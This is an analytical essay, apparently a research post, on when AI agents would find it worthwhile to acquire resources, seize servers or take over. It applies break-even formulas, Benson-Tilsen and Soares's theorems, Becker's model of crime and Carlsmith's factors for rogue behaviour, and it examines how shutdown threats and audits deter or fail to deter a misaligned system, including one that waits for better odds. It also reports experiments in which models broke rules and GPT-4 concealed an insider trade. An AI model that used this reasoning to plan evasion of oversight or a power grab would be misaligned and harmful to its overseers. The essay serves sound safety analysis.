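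### Deadlines and hurry

If the agent has 30 days instead of 100 and spends 20 of them getting the server, it has 10 days left and checks 200 cases. If it never tries, it checks 300, so trying isn't worthwhile even if success is certain. The server's gross usefulness is still positive, since an agent that had it from the start would check 600.

If an agent has *T* days in total, the break-even probability for this server is 20 / (*T* − 20). It is 100% for an agent with 40 days, 25% for one with 100 and about 2% for one with 1,000. Twenty days of lost work matter very little to an agent whose goal extends over years, so the lost time gives much less reason to expect restraint from such an agent.

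Carlsmith lists a long enough time horizon as one of the conditions for an AI system to seek power. A system that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. He thinks many tasks people want AI systems to do are too short to give even a highly competent system a reason to gather resources on a large scale. Other tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years, leave more time for this.

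A reader replying to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* objected that people would rarely want a machine to treat a deadline so rigidly. If it could bring much better coffee one second after a five-minute deadline, they would want it to consider doing so. The objection is reasonable, and softening the deadline changes the result. Suppose that cases checked between day 31 and day 100 still count for half. Measured in full-value cases, not trying is now worth 650, success 900 and failure 450, so the attempt is worthwhile if its probability of success is above 44%.

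Some goals have no deadline but are still urgent, such as the errand Gallow gives Sia, which is to fetch milk as soon as possible. Suppose a job would take *D* days at an agent's present speed, and the agent could double its speed after 20 days of preparation. If it prepared first, it would finish in 20 + *D*/2 days, which is sooner only if *D* is more than 40. Fetching milk takes perhaps half an hour, so almost any preparation adds more time than it saves.

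Urgency gives Sia a reason to leave for the shop at once, but it doesn't always discourage acquisition. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because using them all as test subjects is the fastest way to find a cure. Thorstad doubts that an advanced system would understand its instructions so crudely. But if one did, the urgency would give it a reason to seize resources, because finding a cure is a long job and extra test subjects would shorten it.

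Gallow also imagines a Sia who most wants to calculate the digits of pi, and who must decide whether to continue or to take a break and put humanity's atoms to other uses. He argues that we shouldn't assume she would be willing to stop calculating. Her choice depends on exactly what she wants. If her goal is to have as many digits as possible by some distant date, and the atoms would double her speed, she makes up for a break by calculating for the same length of time afterwards. If she values the calculating itself, or cares much more about today's digits than about next year's, she may never take the break.

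Caring more about the near future has much the same effect as a deadline. Suppose the agent with 100 days values each day's cases 1% less than the previous day's. The days it would give up are the ones it values most, so the break-even probability rises from 25% to about 40%. If the discount is 5% a day, never trying is worth about as much as 199 cases on the first day, while certain success is worth about 141, so the agent should not try even if it is sure to succeed. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate, the economist's term for this kind of impatience, among the possible reasons an agent without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped.

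Bostrom explains that an agent's impatience does not imply that it will eventually stop expanding. The resources that a space probe would gather after a launch 100 million years from now have almost no value to an impatient agent today, but the cost of that launch is just as negligible, because the same discount applies to both. Such an agent is deterred by the delay between spending resources and getting a return, however far off both are.

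### Costs in resources and costs in other things

The probe is a special case because the agent gets back the same kinds of resources it uses, matter and energy. Similarly, if an agent spends $2,000 on a machine that earns $5,000, we can subtract and conclude that the agent is $3,000 richer. We don't need to know what it wants the money for, provided it had $2,000 to begin with and loses nothing by waiting. Acquisitions that return more of a resource than they use are therefore the most favourable cases for predicting an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals.

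We can't subtract 20 days from a server, so we have to convert both into a common measure, and the only one that matters to the agent is progress toward its own goal. Spending 20 days to get the server means checking 200 fewer cases when the agent has cases to check, but it loses nothing when it is waiting for them to arrive. An agent whose only goal was to meet a deadline 20 days away would fail at that goal by spending them. This variation supports Gallow's reply to people who assume that a superintelligence's costs would be low.

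Risk must be converted in the same way. On the first day, when the agent would otherwise go on to check 1,000 cases, a one-in-ten chance of losing the present server reduces the expected total by 100 cases. On day 91, when only 100 cases remain, the same chance reduces it by 10. A failure that led to the agent's shutdown would also lower *U*(after failure), and so raise the break-even probability.

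Getting resources can also damage something the agent values for its own sake, as in Thorstad's example of refusing to rob a bank. Suppose the only spare server belongs to a clinic, and the agent cares about the clinic's patients as well as the cases it checks. If it considers the harm to them as bad as losing 700 cases, a successful theft is worth 900 to it, so it does better to keep checking cases with one server, even if it is certain to get away with the theft. If it considers the harm only as bad as losing 100 cases, and a failed theft harms nobody, the attempt breaks even at about a 29% chance of success.

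Thorstad describes two kinds of misaligned goals that could make an AI system willing to disempower humanity. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the system treats disempowering people as much less bad than it should, like an agent in the clinic example that counts the harm to patients as equal to 100 cases when it should count it as at least 700. In *rapid swamping*, the system values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. If the clinic's server made the agent a hundred times faster, it could check 80,000 cases in the remaining 80 days, and a penalty of 700 would hardly affect its decision. A fixed penalty can therefore deter an agent from taking a modest gain but not an enormous one, so it misrepresents people who treat certain acts as forbidden whatever the gain.

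### The highest risk worth taking

Tarsney considers an agent that can stay in its present position or gamble on reaching a stronger one. With probability *q*, the gamble leads to an outcome that the agent would rather avoid. Otherwise, it leads to the stronger position. The agent should accept the gamble if

(1 − *q*) × *U*(stronger position) + *q* × *U*(bad outcome) is greater than *U*(present position)

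Rearranging this gives the highest risk worth taking:

highest *q* = [*U*(stronger position) − *U*(present position)] / [*U*(stronger position) − *U*(bad outcome)]

This is one minus the break-even probability when the best alternative is the agent's present position. It is above zero whenever the agent strictly prefers the stronger position, because the value of the gamble approaches the value of the stronger position as *q* shrinks towards zero. For small enough *q*, the gamble is therefore worth more than the present position.

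Tarsney's two results therefore have different implications for risk. If the stronger position widens the agent's range of lotteries in every direction, almost any agent with preferences will accept some small enough risk to reach it. If it only adds options, as the coffee voucher does, the agent may or may not accept a risk to reach it. A coffee drinker will take some risk to get the voucher and a tea drinker won't, but neither will take a risk to avoid having it.

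In the broken vending machine example, the risk an agent should accept depends on its preferences. The token raises one drink's probability from a third to a half. Suppose that trying to get it may jam the machine so that it dispenses only water. The agent that values coffee half as much as tea, and water not at all, expects 0.625 with the token and 0.5 without it, so it should accept a risk of up to 20%. An agent that values only tea should accept up to 33%, and one that values tea and coffee equally, and water not at all, should accept up to 11%.

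A weaker token can be worth almost no risk. If it raised the chosen drink's probability only to 34%, leaving 33% for each of the others, it would still improve the agent's range in every direction, and Tarsney's strongest result would still apply. But the first of these agents should then refuse any risk above 1%. So the result guarantees that nearly every agent would give up something for the stronger position, but it sets no minimum on how much, and it doesn't measure what getting the position actually requires.

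In the server example, if waiting were the only drawback and success were certain, the agent would wait up to 50 days for the server, because 50 days at double speed produce the same 1,000 cases as 100 days at the old speed. The wait is only 20 days, so the server is worth getting. If the agent can improve its code instead, the longest acceptable wait falls to 32.5 days. An agent with only 30 days in total and no way to improve its code would wait at most 15 days. The server would still help this agent, but not enough to justify a 20-day wait.

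An agent may be willing to give up or risk a great deal when the potential gain is large and its present prospects are poor. Tarsney discusses *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Suppose the agent's best outcome has a utility of 1, its worst has a utility of 0, and a failed bid for absolute power leads to the worst. The highest acceptable risk of failure is then 1 − *U*(present position). An agent that can already expect 0.95 should accept no more than a 5% risk, while one that can expect only 0.1 should accept up to 90%. Tarsney makes the same qualification without the numbers, saying that absolute or nearly absolute power will tempt most agents of this kind unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides.

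To forecast an agent's behaviour, we would need to know how often its price exceeds the actual cost. Tarsney writes that it would be most interesting to calculate how likely a superintelligent agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and the consequences of failure are severe. He leaves that calculation to future research because it requires well-founded assumptions about such an agent's likely goals and the costs and risks it would face.

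## Acquisitions that pay for themselves

A solar panel takes energy to make and, if it lasts, supplies more than it took. An acquisition is *self-financing* when it returns at least the resources it uses. An agent that makes such an acquisition ends up with everything it started with and something extra, so we don't need to know how it would compare different resources, such as a day's work and a server. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model around such cases in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to formalize Omohundro's claims. Theirs is the main formalization of those claims that tracks what an agent spends as well as what it gains.

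### The model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for every region. It has a pool of resources, and the resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up those resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources the agent doesn't send out stay in the pool. A resource can be anything that makes an action possible, such as a manufacturing technique or a spacecraft that gives the agent access to a new region.

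When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It knows exactly what every action will do, and it picks the plan with the highest total. If it gives a region the same score whatever happens there, it is *indifferent* to that region and acts there only for resources it can use elsewhere. The motivating example is the region where people live, because other writers had suggested that a powerful machine would leave humanity alone.

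### Free and cheap lunches

A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region. At each step, the agent puts in a set of resources *P* and gets back a set *Q* that contains everything in *P*, and in at least one step *Q* also contains something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the cheap lunch with solar panels, which don't quite fit their own definition. A panel takes time to generate as much energy as was put into it, so the early time steps return less than they use. We can repair the example by making each time step as long as the payback period. The energy is then used and recovered within a single step, but the agent can't use it for anything else in the meantime.

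That restriction is how opportunity cost enters the model. A lunch is *compatible* with the agent's plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves spare. Suppose the agent that checks insurance cases is indifferent to the clinic that owns the spare server. The agent's working time is a resource that it can send to only one region a day and gets back the next morning. Obtaining the server takes all of its working time for 20 days. This is a cheap lunch, because the agent gets its time back every day and also gets the server on the last day. But the lunch is compatible only with plans that leave the agent free for 20 of the 100 days, which rules out a plan to check cases every day.

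Getting a resource for free is compatible with every plan, whatever the agent wants. But such opportunities are hard to find, since even picking up a coin from the pavement takes a few seconds.

### Three theorems

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and one of its best plans leaves enough spare resources for a cheap lunch there. By Theorem 1, at least one best plan then takes resources from the region. To prove this, start with a best plan that takes nothing from the region, and add the lunch. At every step, the agent gets back whatever resources it puts into the lunch, so it never runs short elsewhere and the other regions end up exactly as before. The new plan is as good as the old one because the agent is indifferent to the only region that changed.

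Taking the region's resources is also no better than leaving them, so the agent may do either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim only that it is hard to rule out the agent taking something. Even that claim holds only if the model includes every cost, because any extra cost of taking the resources would make leaving them the better choice.

Theorem 2 turns permission into a prediction. Let *u* be the best result the agent can get in the other regions without gaining anything from this one. Let *v* be the result of some plan for the other regions that relies on resources from a compatible cheap lunch here. The lunch has to supply what the plan needs by the time the plan needs it. If

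*v* > *u*

then every best plan takes something from the region. The proof is short. Combining the plan with the lunch gives *v*, and a plan that takes nothing gives at most *u*. The region itself adds the same fixed amount to both totals, so a plan that takes nothing can't be the best.

In the server example, *u* is 1,000 cases. The agent could instead spend 20 days getting the server and then check 20 cases a day, so *v* is 1,600, and every best plan takes something from the clinic. If the agent has only 30 days, *u* is 300 and *v* is 200. The server is still as useful and the cheap lunch is unchanged, but the theorem no longer applies because *v* is less than *u*.

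The condition *v* > *u* is therefore the test for positive net usefulness when success is certain. Theorem 2 accounts for opportunity cost correctly. But it assumes an acquisition that is worth its cost and shows that a perfect planner won't pass up everything in the region. It doesn't establish how often acquisitions are worth their cost. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious.

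Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let *Δ* be the difference between the scores it gives to the best and worst states the region could be in. If

*v* > *u* + *Δ*

then every best plan still takes something. An agent that would count the worst possible harm to the clinic as equal to 100 cases will take something, since 1,600 is more than 1,100. If it would count that harm as equal to 700 cases, the theorem leaves the question open, because 1,600 is less than 1,700. The agent might still find a way of getting the server that did the clinic little harm.

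"Takes something" means gaining any new resource, so an agent that removed one fallen branch from a forest and never came back would satisfy all three theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to pursue actions that yield more resources than they consume, but each theorem is about a single agent whose scores are already fixed. To extend the theorems to most agents, we'd have to know for how many goals *v* exceeds *u*.

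### The Bit Universe

The claim that an agent would take all of a region's resources rather than a few comes from a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region contains *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may give bits in some regions more weight than bits in others.

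If the agent gives no weight to region *h*, and the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, every best plan burns all the bits in *h*, or all but one. A plan that leaves two of them unburned can be improved. If there is still a 0 outside *h*, the agent could burn one of the leftover bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If there isn't, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside *h*, because *h* hasn't supplied enough energy to change *m* zeros. It would have done better to spare that bit and burn a leftover one instead. If the spared bit is a 0, the agent can burn the second leftover bit to turn it into a 1.

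The result depends on having plenty of zeros to change. If region *h* has four bits and there is only one 0 elsewhere, one unit of energy is enough, and some optimal plans leave three of the four bits alone.

It also depends on the agent needing no energy to reach the bits in *h*. If reaching each bit takes the full unit that burning it yields, the agent gains nothing and has no reason to touch the region. If each bit takes half a unit, the agent still has reason to burn all four, though it gains only two units. If the four bits take 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.5 units, it should burn only the first two. A uniform energy requirement below one unit therefore protects none of the region, while requirements that rise above one unit protect part of it.

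An agent that cares about region *h* also changes it. It turns as many bits as it can into 1s and burns others for energy, so that *h* ends up with at most one 0. Which bits it burns can depend on the state of other regions. Say there are three bits: a 1 in a region with weight 1, a 0 in a region with weight 2 and a 0 in a region with weight 3. The agent burns the 0 with weight 2 to turn the one with weight 3 into a 1, which leaves 1s with a total weight of 4. It spares the bit with weight 1, even though it cares least about that region, because that bit is already a 1.

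Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that people living in *h* would be unlikely to get what they want, whatever weight the agent gave the region. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, is not persuaded. He agrees that agents that care nothing for us won't treat us well, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without regard for their welfare. But he argues that the weights come from outside the model, and that designers who gave *h* a large weight would get an agent that moved resources into it. He also points out that most actors sometimes move resources from one place to another, and should. Disempowering humanity would take transfers on a much larger scale, and the theorems don't establish that agents would make them.

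Thorstad is right about the theorems, but his remedy works only if the designers can put the right things into the score as well as give it a large weight, since people who live in *h* may not want every bit to be a 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point when they appeal to the complexity of human preferences, but that separate premise concerns what an agent does with a region it values, not whether taking resources leaves the agent better off.

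### The energy in a square metre of land

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to put the burden of proof on anyone who says that a superintelligent machine with no preferences about what happens to people would leave them alone. That person must argue that the resources in the people's region are "not worth the cost of acquiring". Bensinger (2015), summarizing the paper in *From the MIRI Blog*, similarly says that such agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are useful enough to outweigh the cost of extraction.

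The authors doubt that anyone can make the argument. They write that each square metre of land receives about 10 megajoules (MJ) of sunlight a day, and that its plants and other living matter hold another 100 MJ of chemical energy.

These figures are for the total energy present, before subtracting the energy used to collect it. They come from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), in which the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculates how fast microscopic self-copying robots could consume the living world. He estimates that each square metre of land holds about 10 kg of living matter, with 10 MJ of recoverable energy per kilogram. His figure for sunlight is an upper estimate that assumes eight hours under a cloudless sky.

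Freitas also estimates that building such robots by the methods he thinks most likely would dissipate about 100 MJ per kilogram of robot. The carbon in 10 kg of living matter is enough for roughly 2.3 kg of robots, so turning all of it into robots would dissipate about 230 MJ, more than twice the energy the living matter contains. Freitas warns that chemical energy alone may not be enough to complete the conversion. In theory, a much more efficient process might dissipate only 0.1 MJ per kilogram, but he knew of no design that could achieve this.

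An agent that wanted energy rather than robots would need much less machinery. Suppose the living matter on each square metre holds 100 MJ, and a one-kilogram harvester takes 100 MJ to build. If the harvester wears out after clearing one square metre, the agent gains nothing. If it can clear a hundred, building it takes only 1 MJ per square metre. We can't tell from the gross figure which case we are in, because it is 100 MJ per square metre in both.

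Sunlight is a better example for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument because it keeps coming. Suppose a collector takes 100 MJ per square metre to build and turns a fifth of the sunlight into usable energy, yielding 2 MJ per square metre a day. It recovers the energy used to build it after 50 days, so an agent with only a month left should not build one. An agent with years ahead of it can expect a large surplus, even if the collector takes ten times as much energy to build.

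The far greater supply of energy elsewhere is a good reason to expect an agent to delay stripping the Earth, but a weak reason to expect it never to do so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that the agent could take the energy elsewhere *and* strip the Earth, so a critic must show that the second is not worth doing in addition to the first. They are right if the two don't compete for anything, but early on they probably would. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a swarm of solar collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. On its figures, a square metre there would intercept about 780 MJ a day, nearly eighty times as much as Freitas allows for a square metre of ground. While collectors are scarce, putting one on Earth means giving up a much better site. Once the agent can make as many as it likes, it no longer has this reason to leave the Earth alone.

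The paper's last piece of evidence is that people have readily obtained a surplus from the Earth's resources. That is true, and it shows that the first part of those resources is worth taking, since people have mostly begun with the richest soils and the shallowest ores. The rest may or may not be worth the effort, as in the example of the four bits with rising costs, and human history provides much less evidence about that.

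### Costs outside the model

Energy is only one of the costs of acquisition, and the model omits several others. The agent always knows what its actions will do, so no attempt fails. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this comes close to assuming omniscience. In the break-even formula, it is equivalent to setting the probability of success at 100%.

Unused resources also stay in the pool from one step to the next, and the agent never has to guard, repair or cool them. By the same free-disposal argument, resources in this model "are never detrimental". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) derives the same inequality but adds that when acquisition takes time or provokes a response, the calculation must include those effects.

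Other people's responses to the agent are hard to fit into the model, because what happens in a region depends only on that region's state and on what the agent does there. The model can represent the clinic's staff locking the server room so that the agent gets less out of the clinic. But it can't represent them driving across town and cutting the power to the agent's own office, because nothing the agent does in one region can damage another. The model therefore leaves out the risk of retaliation, which is one of the main reasons people don't rob their neighbours. The authors' prediction that an agent will trade only while trade yields more than force has the same limitation.

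The agent also has no preferences about its own conduct as such, because it scores only the regions' final states. Some preferences about conduct can still be included through those states. If the clinic's final state includes the fact that someone robbed it, an agent that dislikes robbery is no longer indifferent to the clinic, and its dislike becomes part of *Δ*. Theorem 3 then applies only if the gain is larger than the dislike.

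Finally, the model scores only the last state. An agent that spends a million steps preparing and one step producing does as well as an agent that produces the same result at once. Thorstad's restatement of the model adds up the scores over all the steps instead. The proofs still work, but *v* now has to make up for whatever the agent failed to produce while it was acquiring resources. This makes the condition for Theorem 2 harder to meet, especially for an agent that cares more about the near future.

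### Impatient agents and space probes

A probe that settles another star and builds more probes there may be the most extreme case of an acquisition that returns more resources than it uses. It uses very little compared with what it brings in, but the return takes a very long time. Nothing travels faster than light, so an agent's territory can't grow exponentially to keep up with an exponential discount. Bostrom replies that the discount reduces the weight of the resources used in a later launch as well as the weight of the return, which is easy to check with algebra.

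Suppose the agent values resources a year from now at a fraction *δ* of their value today. A launch in year *t* costs *c* and brings in *r* after a further *d* years. Its value today is

*δ*^*t* × (*δ*^*d* × *r* − *c*)

The launch date appears only in the first factor, which is always positive. If a launch is worthwhile this year, the same launch is worthwhile in 100 million years, so Bostrom is right that there is no cut-off date. The bracket is positive, and the launch worthwhile, only if *r*/*c*, the return on each unit spent, is larger than (1/*δ*)^*d*. This is the factor Bostrom means when he says that the two discounts are equal "modulo a constant factor".

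The return needed to justify a slow acquisition can be enormous if the agent discounts the future. If it values each year 1% less than the one before, a probe that takes 100 years to deliver its return must bring back 2.7 times the resources spent on it to break even. That multiple rises to about 23,000 for a probe that takes 1,000 years, and to more than 10^43 for one that takes 10,000 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates let us compare these thresholds with what a probe might return. They aimed to show that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also spread between galaxies. Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, and uses the energy to mine the planet and turn it into more collectors. On their assumptions, a square metre of collector would take about 700 MJ to make and launch, and would return that energy in about three days. But processing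 the material and putting the collector in orbit takes five years, so the pace depends almost entirely on that delay rather than on energy. Even so, the process consumes the whole planet in 31 years.

The swarm then launches the probes. Each carries a 30-gram self-copying payload and, in the slowest version, a 35-tonne fission rocket for braking at its destination. Launching one at half the speed of light gives it about 5 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy. Launching two to each of the 116 million galaxies within reach would use half an hour of the swarm's output. A faster version with fusion rockets would use six hours of output. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) also takes it as established that such probes are feasible and need little energy, and discusses what they should do when they arrive.

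These are estimates for technology that doesn't exist, and they depend heavily on the size of the payload. With a 500-tonne payload, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, the launches would use the swarm's entire output for about 750 to 11,400 years, depending on the type of probe. They also say that if large dust particles are ten times as common as they assume, it would be hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies. The estimates assume the swarm is already built, and they don't include the work of inventing the technology.

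Suppose a pair of the slower probes reaches a star like the Sun. In one year, a new swarm there would collect about two trillion times the energy needed to launch the pair. Counting only that year's energy, an agent with a discount rate of 1% a year should accept a wait of up to about 2,800 years. With the heavy payload, the launch takes 17 million times as much energy, but the longest acceptable wait only falls to about 1,200 years. Collecting a billion times as much energy would add about 2,000 years. The discount rate matters far more than the launch energy or the energy collected. At 0.1% a year, the longest acceptable wait for the original pair is about 28,000 years.

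An agent that discounts the future by 1% a year would keep settling nearby stars for as long as there were any, as Bostrom says. It would never send a probe to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, because no quantity of resources could make up for the delay. It should also travel in short hops and start using each new star's resources before moving on, because delay matters more to it than energy. Armstrong and Sandberg instead recommend flying directly to distant galaxies, since a long flight takes hardly more energy than a short one.

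Bostrom's reply also assumes that every later launch is much like the first. If the nearest unclaimed star is farther away each time, the delay grows until the return no longer makes up for it, and expansion stops. Expansion also stops if the agent has a deadline, since an agent that cares only about the next 10,000 years has no use for a probe that yields a net gain only in year 10,001. If the agent must use resources now to be able to launch later, it discounts the return but not the resources it uses, so a sufficiently distant launch is never worth preparing for. The reply also doesn't cover agents for whom extra resources are worth less and less, such as one that has already checked its 32 paperclips many times.

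There are also goals that benefit from waiting. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic argue that the energy needed for a computation is proportional to temperature, so a joule will power more computing as the universe cools, perhaps 10^30 times more in the end. A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible, and didn't mind when it happened, might gather its energy early and store it for an immensely long time. It would lose nothing by the delay, and would mainly need to spend resources on keeping the stockpile safe.

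## The risk of failing or being caught

An agent that tries and fails to get resources loses at least the time and effort it put into the attempt. If somebody notices, they may also fine the agent, lock it up or switch it off. In the server example so far, an agent that failed went back to checking insurance cases at its old speed, which is about the mildest failure possible.

### Becker's model of crime

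The standard way of counting the cost of punishment comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974), he assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility is higher than what they could get by using the same time and resources in another way. Suppose the offence brings in an income of *Y*, the chance of conviction is *p*, and the punishment is as bad for the offender as losing an amount *f*. Then

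expected utility of the offence = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

Say a burglar can steal $1,000 in an evening, and a conviction would be as bad as losing $5,000. If the burglar values every dollar equally, a one-in-ten chance of conviction leaves the burglary worth $500 on average. That beats honest work paying $300 for the evening, but not honest work paying $600. If the chance of conviction doubles, the burglary is worth nothing on average. The police can therefore deter this burglar by catching more thieves, and an employer can do it by paying better wages.

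Becker concluded that some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, and that we needn't assume their basic motives differ too. The model can still account for scruples like Thorstad's, since *Y* includes psychological gains and losses as well as money.

The formula also allows for attitudes to risk. A one-in-ten chance of losing $5,000 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $50,000 both cost $500 on average. Someone who dislikes risk will fear the second more, and someone who enjoys it will fear the first more. People with experience of the courts often say that the chance of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of the sentence. In Becker's model, this implies that offenders enjoy risk. If they were indifferent to it, a government could save money on police and courts by convicting very few offenders and punishing them very severely.

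That policy needs a punishment that can grow without limit. The agent that checks insurance cases doesn't mind fines or prison as such. A penalty can only stop it from checking cases it would otherwise have checked, so no penalty can be worse for it than immediate shutdown. Once shutdown is the penalty, the only ways left to deter the agent are to make success less likely or less rewarding, or to give it something better to do.

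### When failure means shutdown

Suppose the agent's owners will shut it down on day 20 if it fails to get the server. It will have checked nothing by then, so *U*(after failure) falls from 800 cases to zero. Success is still worth 1,600 cases and never trying is still worth 1,000, so the break-even probability rises from 25% to 62.5% (1,000 divided by 1,600). If the agent could instead check 1,350 cases by improving its code, it would need about an 84% chance of getting the server to break even.

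These thresholds are high because the agent has a lot to lose. Another agent might have a slower server, and a third a faster one. For each of them, the extra server would again take 20 of their 100 days to get and would add 10 cases a day.

| Cases a day at present | Cases lost if failure means shutdown | Break-even probability without shutdown | Break-even probability with shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
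| 2 | 160 | 5% | 21% |
| 10 | 800 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 30 | 2,400 | 75% | 94% |

All three agents face the same threat of shutdown, but the fastest would lose fifteen times as much as the slowest. Becker similarly notes that a prison sentence of a given length generally costs more to people who could earn more outside.

Failing and getting caught, treated so far as the same event, can happen separately. An agent can fail without anyone noticing, or get what it wanted and lose it when an auditor arrives. Suppose the owners might catch the agent on day 20 and shut it down. If they don't, it has a 50% chance of getting the server and can expect 1,200 cases. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below one in six. If the agent were certain to get the server unless caught, that threshold would rise to 37.5%.

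The timing of the punishment also matters. If the agent gets the server on day 20, it will have checked 1,000 cases by day 70, as many as it would have checked in 100 days without the server. A shutdown after day 70 doesn't deter the agent, even if it is certain.

Shutdown, like the fixed penalty for harming the clinic's patients, doesn't deter the agent if the gain is large enough. If the new server made the agent ten times as fast, success would be worth 8,000 cases, and the break-even probability would be only 12.5%.

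### Carlsmith's five factors

Carlsmith divides the agent's decision into parts that people might be able to change separately. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* applies this approach to an AI system that could try to take over the world. The 2025 essay extends it to "rogue" behaviour in general, meaning attempts to gain or keep power in harmful ways that nobody intended. Five factors determine whether the system prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option.

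*Satisfaction* is how much the system values its best non-rogue option. *Ambition* is how much it values the situation it would be in after a successful attempt, leaving aside how it got there. *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes the things it would have to do on the way, such as lying. The other two factors are the chance of success and how much it dislikes trying and failing. If we write *S* for the value of the non-rogue option, *A* for the value of the situation after success, *I* for the inhibition and *F* for the value of a failed attempt, the break-even probability is

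(*S* − *F*) / (*A* − *I* − *F*)

For the agent facing shutdown, *S* is 1,000 cases, *A* is 1,600 and *F* is zero. If it dislikes what it would have to do as much as losing 300 cases, it needs a 77% chance of success instead of 62.5%. Subtracting *I* from *A* is a simplification, and Carlsmith warns that the two may interact in more complicated ways.

*A* has to be the value of the success the agent could actually achieve. Carlsmith imagines someone who would quite like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but could conquer it only with nuclear weapons. Even if they had no scruples about killing, they would end up ruling a wasteland. Similarly, an AI system that needs help from systems with different goals would probably have to share whatever they won.

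Carlsmith also considers a version of Bostrom's paperclip example in which a system might take over the world to keep checking on a single paperclip. Suppose the system is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, a successful takeover would make it certain, and a failed one would destroy the paperclip. The break-even probability of success is then 99.9%, so even a 1% chance of failure makes the takeover a bad idea.

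Carlsmith uses the framework to argue for combining two kinds of safety measure. "Motivation control" shapes what the system wants, and "option control" shapes what it can do and what would happen if it tried. People prevent crime in both ways, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Under the formula, a moderate inhibition and a moderate chance of failure can together deter a system even if neither would alone. This works less well against a system that has many easy routes to power, because it may find one that doesn't involve anything it dislikes.

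### An agent with little to lose

Shutdown deters the insurance agent because the agent cares about the work its owners give it. A reader who replied to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* doubted that this would be true of a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The reader guessed that such a system would value its best benign alternative at "very close to zero", because its values would hardly overlap with ours.

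Suppose a system's job is to check insurance cases, but it only cares about finding large prime numbers. If it does its job, it will find 10 primes in spare moments. If it tries to seize the company's servers, it will find 1,000 if it succeeds and none if it fails, because its owners will shut it down. The break-even probability of success is 1% (10 divided by 1,000). If the job leaves it no spare moments, the break-even probability is zero, because the system would find no primes by working and so loses nothing by being shut down. Any chance of success then makes the attempt worthwhile.

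The reply is correct about the formula, and it is the most serious objection to relying on the threat of shutdown. But the threshold depends on how the alternative compares with failure, and both could be close to zero or far from it. If the owners would respond to a failed attempt by deleting primes the system had already found, and the system considered that as bad as losing 50 new ones, the threshold would be about 5% even with no spare moments.

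The alternatives to acting now also include waiting. If the system has a 5% chance of seizing the servers today but expects a 30% chance next year, waiting is worth 300 primes to it. An attempt today that could end in shutdown would need at least a 30% chance of success to be worthwhile. This gives a patient system a reason to behave well, but only until its chances improve.

Another reader pointed out that a system with strange goals could still sell its labour, build up wealth lawfully and spend it on those goals. If people allowed this, the system would have a good deal to lose. People could also promise it resources for cooperating. A promise worth 200 primes would raise the threshold from 1% to 20%, but only if the system believed it. If it thought there was an even chance that people would break the promise and leave it with its 10 primes, the threshold would be only about 10%. The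 first reader doubted that anyone could make such a promise credible. How much a misaligned system values its alternatives therefore depends on human laws and institutions as well as on its goals.

### Fines, audits and stakes in experiments

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested how GPT-4, now a very old model, would behave when breaking a rule was profitable. They had it act as a stock trader in a simulated company. As Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) recount in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, the model made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its manager and then concealed its reasoning in its report. Strongly worded prohibitions made the deception less common but did not eliminate it.

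Okamoto and colleagues tested Becker's theory more directly. They had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant whose instructions included an environmental law requiring certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the law saved $2,400. In some versions, the instructions also described how the state enforced the law. The weakest enforcement was an "unlikely" audit with a fine of $2,400, which makes breaking the law cheaper on average unless an audit is certain. The strongest was a "likely" audit with a fine of $7,200, which makes breaking the law more expensive on average if the chance of an audit is above one in three.

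Some models responded much as Becker would predict. When the law was worded as a requirement, Gemini 3 Flash complied 34% of the time under the weakest enforcement and 100% under the strongest. Others, such as Qwen 3.5 Flash, complied every time under both. The chance of an audit and the size of the fine rose together, so we can't tell from the results which of the two the models responded to.

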